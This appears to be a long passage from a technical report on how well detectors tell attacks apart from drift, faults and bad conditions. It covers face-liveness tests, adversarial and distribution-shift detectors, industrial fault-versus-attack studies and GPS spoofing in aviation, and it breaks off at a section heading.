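$$\text{BPCER} = \frac{\text{genuine samples classified as attacks}}{\text{all genuine samples}}$$

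BPCER is therefore the false-positive rate, and APCER is 100% minus the true-positive rate for one type of attack.

Testers report APCER separately for each attack type because an average depends on the mix of attacks in the test, while a real attacker can choose the type that works best. In NIST's evasion test, for example, an algorithm from the Korean company Kakao Brain caught all 256 attacks of one type but missed 57% of 207 silicone masks. Pooling the two gives a miss rate of about 25%. With 2,000 attacks of the first type, the pooled rate would have been about 5%, even though the algorithm would have been just as weak against masks.

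Both rates describe only the detector. In *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters*, the accredited laboratory iBeta distinguishes such tests from full-system tests, which also cover face comparison. A mask that passes the detector but looks nothing like the account holder should still fail that comparison.

### NIST's 2023 test

Ngan and colleagues ran 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine samples, mostly still pictures. The results are good evidence of how widely detectors can differ on the same attacks, but they are a poor guide to today's products because the developers submitted their software in January and February 2023.

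NIST kept the pictures on its own computers and did not tell developers which attacks it would use, though all of them were publicly known. Afterwards it named only the types that several developers' algorithms detected well. The table shows the share of impersonation attacks each algorithm missed when its threshold was set to reject 1% of genuine pictures. The last column shows the result of combining the scores of four leading algorithms.

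| Attack | Pictures | Best algorithm | Tenth-best | Four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo on paper or a screen | 1,417 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| The same, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% | 6% | 0% |
| Silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Undisclosed (type 7) | 4,573 | 1.2% | 42% | 0.6% |
| Undisclosed (type 1) | 1,119 | 7% | 47% | 0.4% |
| Undisclosed (type 4) | 619 | 13% | 59% | 10% |

The best algorithms had nearly solved the detection of ordinary photos, but success on those photos did not reliably predict success on other attacks. More than half of the 82 algorithms missed about 90% or more of type 1 attacks.

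The zoomed pictures leave out the attacker's hands and the edges of the paper or tablet. Error rates rose for all the algorithms on these pictures, in some cases by a lot. Some of them had probably learned to treat hands and edges as signs of an attack, much as prompt-injection detectors learn to recognise trigger words.

Rankings also depended on which error NIST held fixed. An algorithm from the British company iProov was the best on type 1 when the threshold had to catch 99% of attacks, but it also rejected 6.9% of genuine pictures. When NIST allowed only 1% of genuine pictures to be rejected, the same algorithm missed every attack. It had failed to process 1.6% of the genuine pictures, and NIST counts each failure as an alarm, so no useful threshold could bring its rejections down to 1%.

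NIST set these thresholds on the test pictures themselves, which flatters the algorithms slightly, as it did the detectors in Liu's tests.

When NIST added up four algorithms' scores for each picture, misses on type 1 fell from 7% for the best single algorithm to 0.4%. This suggests that the algorithms often failed on different pictures. NIST picked four that had already done well, so the result may overstate the benefit of combining algorithms. In the evasion test, another group of four did worse than the best single algorithm, missing 15% of zoomed photos compared with 6%.

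Video helped some algorithms but not others. NIST compared 79 videos of impersonation attacks with stills from the same sessions, again allowing 1% of genuine samples to be rejected. With video, the share of attacks missed fell from 3% to 1% for one leading algorithm and rose from 1% to 4% for another. Each video is 1.3% of the total, so the fall reflects a difference of one video and the rise a difference of two.

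### The Homeland Security tests

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also tests active systems, with real people holding phones. Its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally tested six active and 12 passive systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the passive systems met the limit for rejecting genuine people, but only one met the limit for accepting attacks. Of the active systems, two met the limit for rejections and three met the limit for attacks.

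The successful passive system, from the US company Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine people. An active system from Idemia missed 3.3% and rejected 4.8%. Another active system, from Identy.io, missed no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine people, just over the 5% limit.

Paravision (2026) claims to have outperformed the best active system in both security and user experience. It did outperform Idemia's active system on security, but not Identy.io's. The user experience comparison is uneven. *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), a competitor's announcement, points out that DHS tested the passive systems on stored samples and the active ones with live users. Only the active systems' results could suffer if someone misunderstood a prompt or held the phone badly.

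An earlier DHS round, from 2024, had a similar spread of results. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* describes a test of six active and 15 passive systems with 661 volunteers. The active systems rejected between 3.5% and 58.6% of genuine attempts, depending on the system and the phone, and none met the limit of 3%. The later round had a looser limit for active systems, so the number of passes can't show whether the technology improved.

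DHS sorted the attacks into three classes. Facephi, a Spanish company whose software was tested, describes class A as prints and pictures on a screen, class B as paper masks and video playback, and class C as attacks that need specialised hardware and a large investment. DHS counted each active system once on iPhones and once on Android phones, which gave 12 combinations. Ten met the limit for class A, but only six did for classes B and C.

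DHS staged more than 1,200 attacks in that round, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Two active and two passive systems stopped them all. The median system missed 2% of the screen and print attacks, and the worst missed 88%. But one of those two passive systems rejected too many genuine people to meet the limit on any of three phones, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*.

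DHS published the results under code names. Companies that did well have since identified themselves, but a buyer cannot find out who sells the system that missed 88%.

### Tests of inserted video

NIST's 2023 test did not cover injection attacks, in which an attacker feeds video into the system instead of presenting a false face to the camera. This is a serious gap because attackers can automate injection, whereas presenting a false face requires someone in front of a camera. iProov (2026), which sells protection against injection attacks, says attackers can run thousands of attempts at once. It welcomes CEN/TS 18099, a European specification for testing injection detection, as an alternative to relying on vendors' own claims.

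Laboratories have begun testing face-spoofing detectors independently, but most of the public results come from the companies that passed. FaceTec (2025) reports that its software rejected all 48 injection attacks in an October 2025 laboratory test, including attacks using emulators and virtual cameras. A second laboratory tried more than 40 types of attack in November and also reported 100% detection. FaceTec says its software stayed within the second test's limit for wrongly rejecting genuine people but does not give the rate.

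These are good results for a small test. But even if the 48 attacks were a random sample of real ones, the software could be accepting up to about 6% of attacks. Even at an acceptance rate of 0.1%, an attacker who makes 10,000 automated attempts would get ten through. Limits on attempts per device or account may therefore matter as much as the detector.

### From test results to daily use

An official test prevents developers from tuning their software to the test pictures or leaving out attacks that the software misses. NIST (2025) lists sequestered data and black-box testing among the features of its face benchmarks.

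Testing every detector on the same stored pictures means that nobody adapts an attack to a particular detector. A criminal who concentrates on one bank's app may succeed much more often than the published rates. NIST's undisclosed attacks partly test how software handles unexpected attacks, but developers could have read about all of them beforehand. Results might be quite different for a kind of fake invented after 2023.

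Real services also allow retries, which help both honest users and attackers. If attempts were independent and Idemia's rates held, about one genuine person in 9,000 would fail three times in a row. Given three attempts, an attacker's chance of getting through would rise from 3.3% to almost 10%.

If one selfie in a thousand were an attack, even Paravision's rates would guarantee only that about one alarm in six was real. The system should therefore probably respond to an alarm by requesting a second photo rather than closing the account.

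### Who gets rejected

Retries help much less when the same person keeps failing for the same reason. In the 2024 DHS round, active systems wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over. The gap between age groups was significant in 10 of the 12 combinations of active system and phone type. DHS found no consistent gap by gender, race or skin tone.

Passive systems did better, with only one or two of the 15 showing significant differences in each demographic comparison. Older people may have had more trouble following the active systems' prompts, or those systems may have analysed their faces less accurately. The passive test cannot be used to tell which explanation is right, because it used stored samples, which left out most of the difficulty of taking the picture.

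NIST looked for differences by race and sex, but not by age. It set each algorithm's threshold to reject about 3% of white men, then compared the rejection rates for other groups. The rates varied by algorithm, with no obvious pattern against any one group. An operator would still have to check its own product, because a single algorithm could have a large gap. That check needs many people from each group. NIST had pictures of 9,265 white women but only 665 of Asian men, and with 665 pictures a true rejection rate of 3% could easily be measured as anywhere from 1.7% to 4.3%.

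## Experiments that separate attacks from drift, faults and bad conditions

The face checks that rejected older volunteers raised alarms when there was no attack. Fog, a worn sensor, a new group of users or a software update can set off other monitors in the same way. An alarm shows only that something was unusual, so the operator still has to find out why.

Laboratory tests often reveal little about whether a detector can tell attacks from drift, faults or bad conditions, because they compare attacked inputs only with clean ones. According to *Discerning the Chaos* (2024), almost all detectors of adversarial examples make only that distinction. A detector that does very well on such a test may be reacting to anything unusual.

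### Attacked pictures and spoiled pictures

Detectors may confuse attacks with random corruption. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued from theory and experiments that a classifier's errors on adversarial examples and on randomly corrupted pictures have the same underlying cause.

Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, built a detector that can reveal both attacks and common corruptions that harm the classifier's performance. A second network reconstructs each picture, and the detector's score measures how much the classifier's probabilities differ between the picture and its reconstruction. This helps an operator who only wants to know when to distrust an answer, but a high score doesn't show whether the cause is an attack or a problem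 such as a dirty lens.

Harmless noise causes more false alarms as it gets stronger. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) set a detector's thresholds on clean pictures, then added random noise and kept only the pictures that the classifier still labelled as before. With noise of up to 8/255, a threshold chosen for a false-positive rate of 1% had a rate of 1.05%. With noise of up to 32/255, that rate rose to 12.38%, and a threshold chosen for 5% had a rate of 17.51%.

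*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 in a test with random noise, and concludes that the detector doesn't mistake natural corruptions for attacks. The test is weak evidence about fog, which lowers the contrast of the whole scene instead of adding speckles. Results for one kind of corruption may not carry over to another. Kalita and Singh, for instance, found that their consistency score added information under noise but not under unfamiliar kinds of shift.

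### Testing whether the inputs have changed

An operator can also compare a batch of recent inputs with older ones to see whether their distribution has shifted. *MAGDiff* (2023) distinguishes label shift from covariate shift. In a label shift, the mix of classes changes but each class looks the same, as when a car leaves a city and passes fewer stop signs. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the correct label for each input stays the same, as when fog settles on the road.

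Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many ways to detect such shifts. The best overall used the outputs of the existing classifier. For each class, it compares the probabilities that the classifier gives to old and new pictures, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic:

$$Z = \max_z \left|F_{\text{old}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z)\right|$$

Here F(z) is the share of pictures where the class probability is at most z. If the "stop" probability is at most 0.6 for 10% of the old pictures and 40% of the new ones, Z is at least 0.3. With K classes and a tolerated false-alarm rate of α, the monitor raises an alarm when the smallest p-value is below α/K. For ten classes and α = 5%, the limit is 0.5%.

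Rabanser and colleagues tested this method on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They altered 10%, 50% or all of the pictures. The table shows how often the method detected each change, averaged over these cases.

| Change | 10 pictures | 100 pictures | 1,000 pictures | 10,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 13% | 43% | 83% | 90% |
| Strong random noise | 17% | 63% | 87% | 100% |
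| Medium rotation, movement and zoom | 30% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Weak random noise | 0% | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Pictures missing from one class | 0% | 7% | 40% | 70% |

Adversarial examples were harder to detect than strong noise and easier than weak noise, so detection speed is weak evidence of what caused a change. The test also can't determine whether a particular picture is an attack.

Rabanser and colleagues also tried to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. They trained a second classifier to tell old pictures from new ones, selected the pictures it scored as most likely to be new, and checked how often the original classifier labelled them correctly. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the total sample. A harmful shift is not necessarily an attack, since fog can also ruin a classifier's accuracy. The method may help operators mainly because a person has to look at the most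 unusual pictures and would probably recognise fog at once.

The test flagged a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, even though the difference did not harm the classifier. Many of the most unusual pictures were sixes, which leaned slightly to the right in the training set.

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced newer tests for batches of inputs. One measures how widely the classifier's internal features are spread, and another measures how those features respond to added noise. With 50 pictures in each batch, both tests flagged every batch of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. The first also flagged 9.75% of batches from CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object, and the second flagged 7.77%. When the researchers raised the thresholds so that only 1% of these harmless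 batches were flagged, the first test still caught 99.93% of the attacked batches and the second caught 99.57%.

These results suggest that an operator can set a threshold that tolerates small, harmless changes. The operator needs examples of those changes in advance, though, and fog may alter pictures much more than switching to CIFAR-10.1 does.

Every picture in the attacked batches was also an attack. In mixed batches, detection by the combined test was much weaker. When 10% of the pictures were attacks, the test flagged 65% of batches of 50 and 96% of batches of 1,000. At 5%, the figures were 15% and 40%, and at 1% the test flagged at most 9% of batches of any size. Part of the reason is that the test compares the new pictures with only 100 older ones. For n reference pictures and m new ones, the effective sample size is

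$$N = \frac{nm}{n+m}$$

which is 33 for a batch of 50 and only 91 for a batch of 1,000. Halving the share of attacks requires an effective sample about four times as large.

On the service with 100 attacks among a million daily inputs, a test on all the traffic would almost certainly miss the attacks, and any alarm it raised would probably come from drift. Testing each account separately could work better, because most of the inputs from an attacker's account may be attacks.

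### Faults and attacks in industrial plants

Plant operators have long had to decide whether a strange reading comes from a fault. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020), which draws on interviews with 19 researchers and plant engineers, warns that faults are frequent and that attackers might hide among them. *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (2023) points out that an attacker may also design an attack to imitate a fault. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) adds that purely statistical detectors have difficulty distinguishing precise, intermittent attacks from ordinary disturbances.

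Müller, Ziras and Heussen trained classifiers on network traffic and physical readings recorded from a laboratory water system with eight tanks (*Assessment of Cyber-Physical Intrusion Detection and Classification for Industrial Control Systems*, 2022). The recordings included 20 cyberattacks, three leaks and six breakdowns of sensors or pumps. The researchers reserved the last two events of each type for testing.

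The best classifier rarely confused faults with attacks. During the faults, it labelled 74 of 123 seconds as a fault, 48 as normal and one as an attack. When an attacker secretly altered messages between devices, it recognised this type of attack in 128 of 142 seconds and labelled the other 14 as normal. It also labelled 45 of 1,546 normal seconds as this attack, so about a quarter of its alarms for the attack were wrong. The data come from very few events, so the results could be quite different for another leak or attacker.

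Physical readings improved detection even of network scans, which don't affect the water. If two attacks look similar in the network traffic but only one changes the tank levels, unchanged levels help identify the other.

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed (2026), in *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins*, had much more trouble identifying attacks. They simulated four oil wells with 15 instruments and added sensor faults, effects of heat and dust, and attacks that altered readings. Their monitor checks twelve physical relations, for example that the flows from the four wells add up to the flow in the pipe they share. A classifier then uses the residuals (the mismatches in these relations) and other signs to estimate the probability of each cause.

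| Cause | Detected | Median delay | Correct cause at alarm | Correct cause six hours later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | 91% | 7.3 hours | 74% | 79% |
| Weather | 96% | 8.2 hours | 81% | 86% |
| Attack | 100% | 1.7 hours | 42% | 73% |

The monitor was fastest at detecting attacks but worst at recognizing them as attacks, because the early evidence often resembled a fault. Attacks by someone who knew the physical relations were even harder to recognize. The monitor detected 45% of those attacks and attributed only 2% to an attacker.

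Aljumaily and colleagues deliberately made some faults and attacks nearly identical, which limited how well any classifier could do. Their monitor also used only sensor readings and weather data, while Müller and colleagues had network records, in which tampering can leave its own traces. Operators trying to tell an attack from a fault should therefore probably look for evidence outside the sensor readings.

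Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, distinguish faults from attacks in systems that manage solar panels, batteries and other small power sources. They trace a suspicious measurement through the software to find where it came from and which commands it influenced, then compare the logged events with patterns typical of each cause. Analysts now do much of this work by hand, which is slow. The evidence so far is five case studies, so there is no error rate, though one of them examines how the method can reach a wrong conclusion.

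Moving a monitor to a new site can also make harmless readings look like attacks. Aljumaily and colleagues moved their monitor to a simulated site with different wells, a warmer climate and noisier instruments. The monitor raised 0.55 false alarms a day, eleven times the target, and labelled every one an attack. Refitting the physical relations on 60 harmless three-day recordings from the new site cut the rate to 0.036 a day. Moving to a real site would probably be harder, since all the simulated sites were based on the same equations.

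Records of real faults would make better tests. *UAV-SEAD* (2026) contains 1,396 drone flight logs with real anomalies in the sensors and position estimates. Running attack detectors on such logs could show how often ordinary faults trigger them.

### Signs that point to a cause

Comparing a sensor with others has the best experimental support. In the oilfield simulation, removing the physical relations and other predictions that link instruments lowered the average F1 score across the four classes (normal, fault, weather and attack) from 0.82 to 0.58. But a second sensor helps only if the same cause doesn't affect both. Yahia and colleagues note that windows and wet roads reflect lidar light much as an attacker's mirror does, and a second lidar might be misled too.

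Repeating a measurement removes many brief errors. Müller and colleagues replaced each prediction with the most common label among the last six. This raised the F1 score for altered messages from 0.85 to 0.98 and for faults from 0.62 to 0.72, but it increased the average detection delay from 0.75 to 3 seconds. They call the result preliminary. An anomaly that persists could still be a fault rather than an attack, because a broken sensor may give the same wrong reading every time.

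An anomaly confined to one account or place may suggest an attack, but the evidence for this is thin. In the oilfield simulation, 70% of attacks altered several sensors connected to the same gateway, while most faults affected one sensor. Removing information about shared gateways, along with related signs, lowered the average F1 score by only 0.007. The effect could be larger for user accounts, since several innocent customers are unlikely to develop the same odd behaviour by chance. But that is a judgement, and a popular new app could bring in many such customers at once.

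A sudden start is also an uncertain sign of an attack. Drift usually builds up slowly, but a sensor can break suddenly and a patient attacker can change a reading gradually. In the simulation, the classifier recognised 48% of the periods with sudden step faults and 48% of those with slowly drifting sensors. It recognised 57% of the periods with gradual attacks and 70% of those in which an attacker suddenly added a constant error. These figures depend on how the researchers designed the faults and attacks, so they can't show how often real attacks start suddenly.

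None of these experiments measured whether the error benefited somebody. It seems reasonable to be more suspicious if a payment system's mistakes all favour the same customer, but some attackers only want disruption, and innocent errors can also favour one party. In the traffic-sign example, "yield" was the second most likely label. A car that failed to stop might suit an attacker, but fog could also make a classifier confuse a stop sign with a yield sign.

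### Checking the traffic sign

Suppose the car's confidence in "stop" falls from 0.98 to 0.55, and that out of 10,000 such drops, fog causes 7,000, a dirty lens 2,990 and a doctored sign 10. The table follows these cases through four checks whose results all point to a doctored sign. The percentages in brackets give the probability of each result for each cause. All the numbers are made up, and the calculation assumes that the results are independent once the cause is known.

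| Result of the check | Fog | Dirty lens | Doctored sign | Chance of a doctored sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 7,000 | 2,990 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Confidence stays low as the car gets closer | 2,100 (30%) | 2,691 (90%) | 9 (90%) | 0.2% |
| The rest of the picture is sharp | 105 (5%) | 1,346 (50%) | 8.6 (95%) | 0.6% |
| A second camera gives the same low confidence | 94.5 (90%) | 67.3 (5%) | 7.7 (90%) | 4.5% |
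| Other cars had trouble with this sign in clear weather | 1.9 (2%) | 1.3 (2%) | 6.2 (80%) | 66% |

The reports from other cars are 40 times as likely with a doctored sign as with fog, so they raise the odds of a doctored sign against fog from about 1 to 12 to more than 3 to 1. The second camera's failure to read the sign clearly hardly changes those odds, because fog and a doctored sign usually affect both cameras, but it rules out most cases of a dirty lens. If the second camera had read the sign clearly, the chance of a dirty lens would have risen to about 99%, and the car could have requested a lens cleaning.

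The calculation leaves out faded signs and signs behind branches, which would produce the same results as a doctored one. If these caused just 30 of the 10,000 drops, and the probabilities in the last column of causes applied to them too, the final chance of a doctored sign would be 22% instead of 66%. The checks can show that the problem is at the sign, but somebody has to look at the picture to tell a sticker from a branch. If an attack leaves the classifier highly confident in a wrong answer, its confidence doesn't drop, so the checks never start.

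### Choosing a response before the cause is known

At 30 miles per hour, the car travels about 13 metres in a second. In that time it can take several more pictures and compare what its cameras show, but it can't wait for a person to inspect the sign.

Logging the alarm does almost no harm if the alarm is false, but it doesn't protect the passengers. Another reading takes a fraction of a second and can remove many brief errors. Slowing down gently leaves time for more readings and usually causes only a short delay. Braking hard could cause a collision with the car behind. Stopping and calling a remote operator could block the road for minutes, and frequent false alarms would keep the operator too busy to deal with real ones.

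It is therefore usually best for the car to start by slowing down and taking more readings, as it would when sensors disagree. If the sign is still unclear near the junction, the car can treat it as a stop sign, since an unnecessary stop at a junction is usually much safer than a missed one. But attackers can exploit a safe mode. In the mirror tests, phantom obstacles stopped the car because it responded cautiously.

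A safe mode may be far more expensive in a factory. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* warns that false alarms could shut down whole units and cause huge losses. Aljumaily and colleagues compared responses by assigning each one a cost, using values they chose to illustrate the method.

| True cause | Ignore | Send maintenance | Correct for weather | Call the security team | Ask an analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
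| Nothing wrong | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Sensor fault | 10 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Weather | 6 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Attack | 60 | 50 | 50 | 2 | 6 |

An operator who is unsure of the cause can still choose a good response by comparing expected costs. To get a response's expected cost, the operator multiplies its cost under each possible cause by the probability of that cause and adds up the results. Suppose the cause must be either a fault or an attack, and the probability of an attack is p. Sending maintenance then has an expected cost of 1 + 49p, asking an analyst 3 + 3p, and calling the security team 8 − 6p. Maintenance has the lowest expected cost if p is below about 4%, the security team if p is above about 56%, and an analyst in between.

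In the simulation, acting on the most likely cause cost an average of 8.80 per recording when the four causes were about equally common. This was about twice the cost of calling the security team for every alarm (4.28), because the classifier mistook many attacks for faults or weather. Choosing the response with the lowest expected cost, including the option to ask an analyst, reduced the average to 3.18. But this policy sent 55% of the recordings with a fault, weather effect or attack to an analyst, so it needs enough skilled staff.

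Waiting six hours before choosing reduced the average cost further, to 2.56, because the monitor had more evidence by then, but the calculation did not include any harm from the delay. Aljumaily and colleagues estimate that acting immediately is better if, in each hour of waiting, an ongoing attack does more than about 0.4% to 0.8% of the damage of a missed attack. Many attacks on a plant could easily do damage that fast.

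## Observation of satellite-navigation spoofing in aviation

Researchers staged the attacks on the oil wells and water tanks, so they knew what had caused each strange reading. Airline crews now encounter false satellite signals on ordinary flights and have to work out the cause while flying the aircraft. Their experience is some of the best evidence of how sensor spoofing affects working systems at scale.

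Most of the affected equipment, such as clocks, moving maps and terrain alarms, is conventional automation that follows fixed rules, so its behaviour is a poor guide to how a neural network would handle a false position. But any system that relied on the same receiver would get the same false signals, and its operators could stop trusting its alarms too.

Armed forces and affiliated groups typically aim spoofing signals at drones and missiles, not airliners, according to Hunt's April 2026 CNN report, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*. They therefore have little reason to hide the effects from airline crews, whereas someone trying to mislead a particular flight might leave less obvious signs.

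### Signs in the cockpit

GPS, the US satellite network, provides both position and time through radio signals that travel more than 20,000 kilometres and are very weak when they arrive. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a guide to satellite-navigation interference in December 2025 and updated it in March 2026. *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), from the RNT Foundation, a US group that campaigns for more resilient navigation, reproduces the FAA's definition of spoofing, under which a receiver may track the false signals alongside the real ones or instead of them.

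The updated guide gives pilots more help in recognising interference. AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* mentions time shifts, positions that disagree and odd moving-map behaviour. Hunt adds that the map may show the aircraft miles from its actual path, or somewhere else while it waits on the runway.

| What the crew may notice | Jamming | Spoofing |
|---|---|---|
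| Satellite position | Missing or marked unavailable | Looks valid but may be many kilometres out |
| Moving map | Relies on other sensors, if there are any | May shift away from the real route |
| Clock | Gets no satellite updates | May change to a wrong time or date |
| Terrain alarm | May be unavailable | May sound at a safe altitude |

Jamming is usually easier to notice than spoofing because, as Military Aerospace's *What happens when an aircraft loses GPS?* explains, the receiver can report that it has lost the satellites. But spoofing can also cause a loss of satellite navigation, according to the FAA, so a lost signal doesn't rule it out. The effects of spoofing can start late and continue after the false signal has stopped, so a crew may notice a problem far from the transmitter. According to slides on the International Civil Aviation Organization's website, GPS may fail for the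 rest of the flight.

The clock is a useful check because even a cheap clock does not gain four hours in a second. A large jump in time is strong evidence of a false signal or a fault, and it is visible even when the false position is close to the real one. A very small time shift would be much harder to notice.

Inertial navigation, a form of dead reckoning based on the aircraft's measured acceleration and rotation, provides another check. If its position estimate can drift by up to 3 kilometres an hour, then after two hours drift could explain a 5-kilometre disagreement with GPS but not a 60-kilometre one.

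This is the same kind of residual test as in cars, and it works only if the two positions are independent. Many aircraft use GPS to correct inertial drift, so a false GPS position can corrupt the inertial one, and the two may agree while both are wrong. A 2024 guide to GPS spoofing, also on ICAO's website, raises the related concern that a corrupted receiver may appear normal. It would be safer to keep one inertial position that GPS never corrects, and to compare both it and the GPS position with radio beacons on the ground.

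Reports from other aircraft can help to distinguish interference from a broken receiver, because a powerful transmitter affects many aircraft at once. In its general manual for pilots, the FAA (2024) lists other crews' reports of clock problems or wrong positions among the signs of interference.

### Counting affected flights

Benoit Figuet, a researcher at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences and founder of SkAI Data Services, told Hunt that GPS interference affects around 900 flights a day. SkAI has tracked interference on its GPSWise site since 2024.

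Other counts are of similar size but do not agree. *ADS-B Data Analysis for GNSS Interference Mapping* (Barodzka, 2026) cites industry tracking that found over 1,500 affected flights a day in 2025, and more than 122,000 in the first four months of that year, or about 1,020 a day. Both figures can be right only if the average rose to about 1,740 a day over the other eight months, or if the two counts define an affected flight differently. In March 2026, Practical Boat Owner's *GNSS-enabled electronic devices have ‘cyber-security vulnerability’* reported that GPSWise showed more than 1,000 aircraft a day appearing to jump hundreds of miles because of spoofing. A month later, Figuet gave a lower figure of 900 for all interference, so the daily number probably varies by at least a few hundred.

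An FAA presentation reports that 209 airlines recorded about 150,000 losses of GPS in about 5 million flights between June 2022 and June 2023, or about three per 100 flights. This count doesn't depend on anyone receiving the aircraft's broadcasts, but it may include ordinary equipment faults and would exclude spoofing in which the receiver kept producing a position.

Voluntary reports probably miss most cases. Finland's transport agency received 1,704 reports of GPS interference in 2025 and 421 in the first two months of 2026, so the rate rose from about 4.7 a day to 7.1. Yet Finnair's chief flight instructor told Hunt that most flights leaving Helsinki southbound encounter interference. Finnair makes around 100,000 flights a year. If a tenth of them leave Helsinki southbound, more than 5,000 would encounter interference, about three times the number of reports from all sources. Crews who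 meet interference every day may also stop reporting it, so the count could fall even as the interference got worse.

The likelihood that an alarm is real depends on how common spoofing is on the route. Suppose an onboard monitor has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. About 99% of its alarms would be real on a route where half of all flights encounter spoofing, but fewer than 1% would be real on a route where one flight in 10,000 does. A crew that knows where spoofing is common can therefore reasonably give more weight to an alarm near the Black Sea than to the same alarm over Kansas.

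### How interference maps work

Most public maps of interference rely on Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B), a system in which each aircraft regularly broadcasts its GPS position and codes that describe how accurate and trustworthy that position is. Networks of ground receivers collect the broadcasts. A mapping service can divide the world into cells and mark those where many aircraft report poor position quality, which may be a sign of jamming.

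To find spoofing, the service can look for impossible movements. For example, an airliner that broadcasts two positions 200 kilometres apart, ten seconds apart in time, would have to be flying at 72,000 kilometres an hour. *Navigating Turbulence*, a 2025 conference paper, used ADS-B data to find hotspots of jamming and spoofing in conflict zones during 2024.

A low position-quality code shows only that the position became less reliable. Felix Metzenthin of Weatherdock, which makes rescue beacons with satellite receivers, told Practical Boat Owner that the widely shared maps show a loss of precision rather than jamming or spoofing. His company has an interest in playing down the problem, but he is right that poor precision can have other causes.

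Faulty receivers are most likely to be mistaken for interference where traffic is thin. Suppose 1% of aircraft have a faulty receiver. A cell with three aircraft then has a 3% chance of containing at least one, which would make at least a third of its traffic look disturbed. Out of 10,000 such cells, about 300 would falsely show interference. But if 90 of 300 aircraft in one cell report poor quality, independent faults practically cannot explain it.

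Barodzka warns against reading the maps as a picture of conditions on the ground. Radio signals at these frequencies travel roughly in straight lines, so an aircraft at height h, in metres, can receive a transmitter at ground level up to a distance of about

$$d = 3.57\sqrt{h}\ \text{km}$$

An airliner at 11,000 metres can receive an interfering signal from a transmitter 374 kilometres away, but a ship's antenna 4 metres above the water can receive it from only about 7 kilometres. Ramsey Faragher, who heads the Royal Institute of Navigation in London, therefore says that interference at sea level is less severe than it looks on maps based on aircraft data. These maps can also miss interference at sea, because a small jammer in a harbour may disrupt every ship nearby without affecting enough aircraft to appear on them.

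The maps have no data where no aircraft fly or no ground station receives their broadcasts. A war zone that airlines avoid may therefore look clear when the interference is at its worst. A spoofed aircraft also broadcasts its false position, so a simple map would put it in the wrong place. Several ground stations can calculate where a broadcast came from by comparing when it reached each of them, without using the position in the message.

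### "Pull up" at a safe altitude

A false position can set off an aircraft's ground proximity warning, an alarm that isn't designed to detect attacks. Modern versions of these warning systems use a stored map of terrain heights to check the path ahead. IATA, the airlines' trade association, notes that satellite positioning is crucial to these systems.

Suppose an airliner is descending over the sea at 2,500 metres, and a spoofer makes its receiver report a position 80 kilometres away, among mountains 3,000 metres high. The warning system's map shows ground above the aircraft's altitude at that position, so the system sounds "Terrain ahead. Pull up!" The system is working as designed, but the false position causes a false alarm about terrain. A crew that knows its true position can recognise the alarm as a sign of spoofing.

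An unnamed commercial pilot told Hunt that crews sometimes have to use the terrain inhibit switch to silence these alarms. That leaves them less protected if they later approach real high ground. The switch typically turns off only the look-ahead function. Older warnings, which use a radio altimeter to measure height above the ground directly, keep working but can come much later if the ground rises steeply.

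Obeying a terrain warning can make sense even when nearly all such warnings are false. Suppose one flight in 100 in an area with spoofing gets a false warning, and one in a million is really heading for high ground. Only about one warning in 10,000 is real. Pulling up is still the better choice if ignoring a real warning does more than about 10,000 times as much harm as a needless climb, and a crash that kills everyone on board easily does. A crew with a clear view of the sea below has much better grounds for dismissing the warning.

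False terrain warnings during spoofing are well documented, but a loss of trust in the system is so far mostly a fear. Ron Hay, president of the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations, told Hunt he worried that pilots would become desensitised to the warnings, as security analysts can to alarms. He said fellow pilots met these warnings regularly, but he had not encountered spoofing or jamming himself. The FAA guide says that interference "can lead to mistrust in flight deck systems" and that lost trust may be difficult to regain. The RNT Foundation lists mistrust and delayed responses among the guide's possible effects on pilots. None of these sources measures how many pilots have reacted late to a real warning.

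Researchers could test whether false terrain warnings affect how quickly crews respond to real ones. They could give two groups of crews the same real warning in a flight simulator, after one group had flown several sessions with false warnings, and compare their response times. Airlines could also compare response times in recorded flight data from routes with and without spoofing.

The evidence of extra work and disruption is firmer. On April 6, 2026, a Finnair flight to Kirkenes in northern Norway had to make a second landing attempt after interference on the first. In 2024, the airline suspended flights to Tartu, Estonia, for a month while the airport improved its ground-based landing equipment. Hay and Figuet both consider the problem manageable, and Hay describes it as an operational headache rather than something passengers need to worry about.

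### Two crashes during interference

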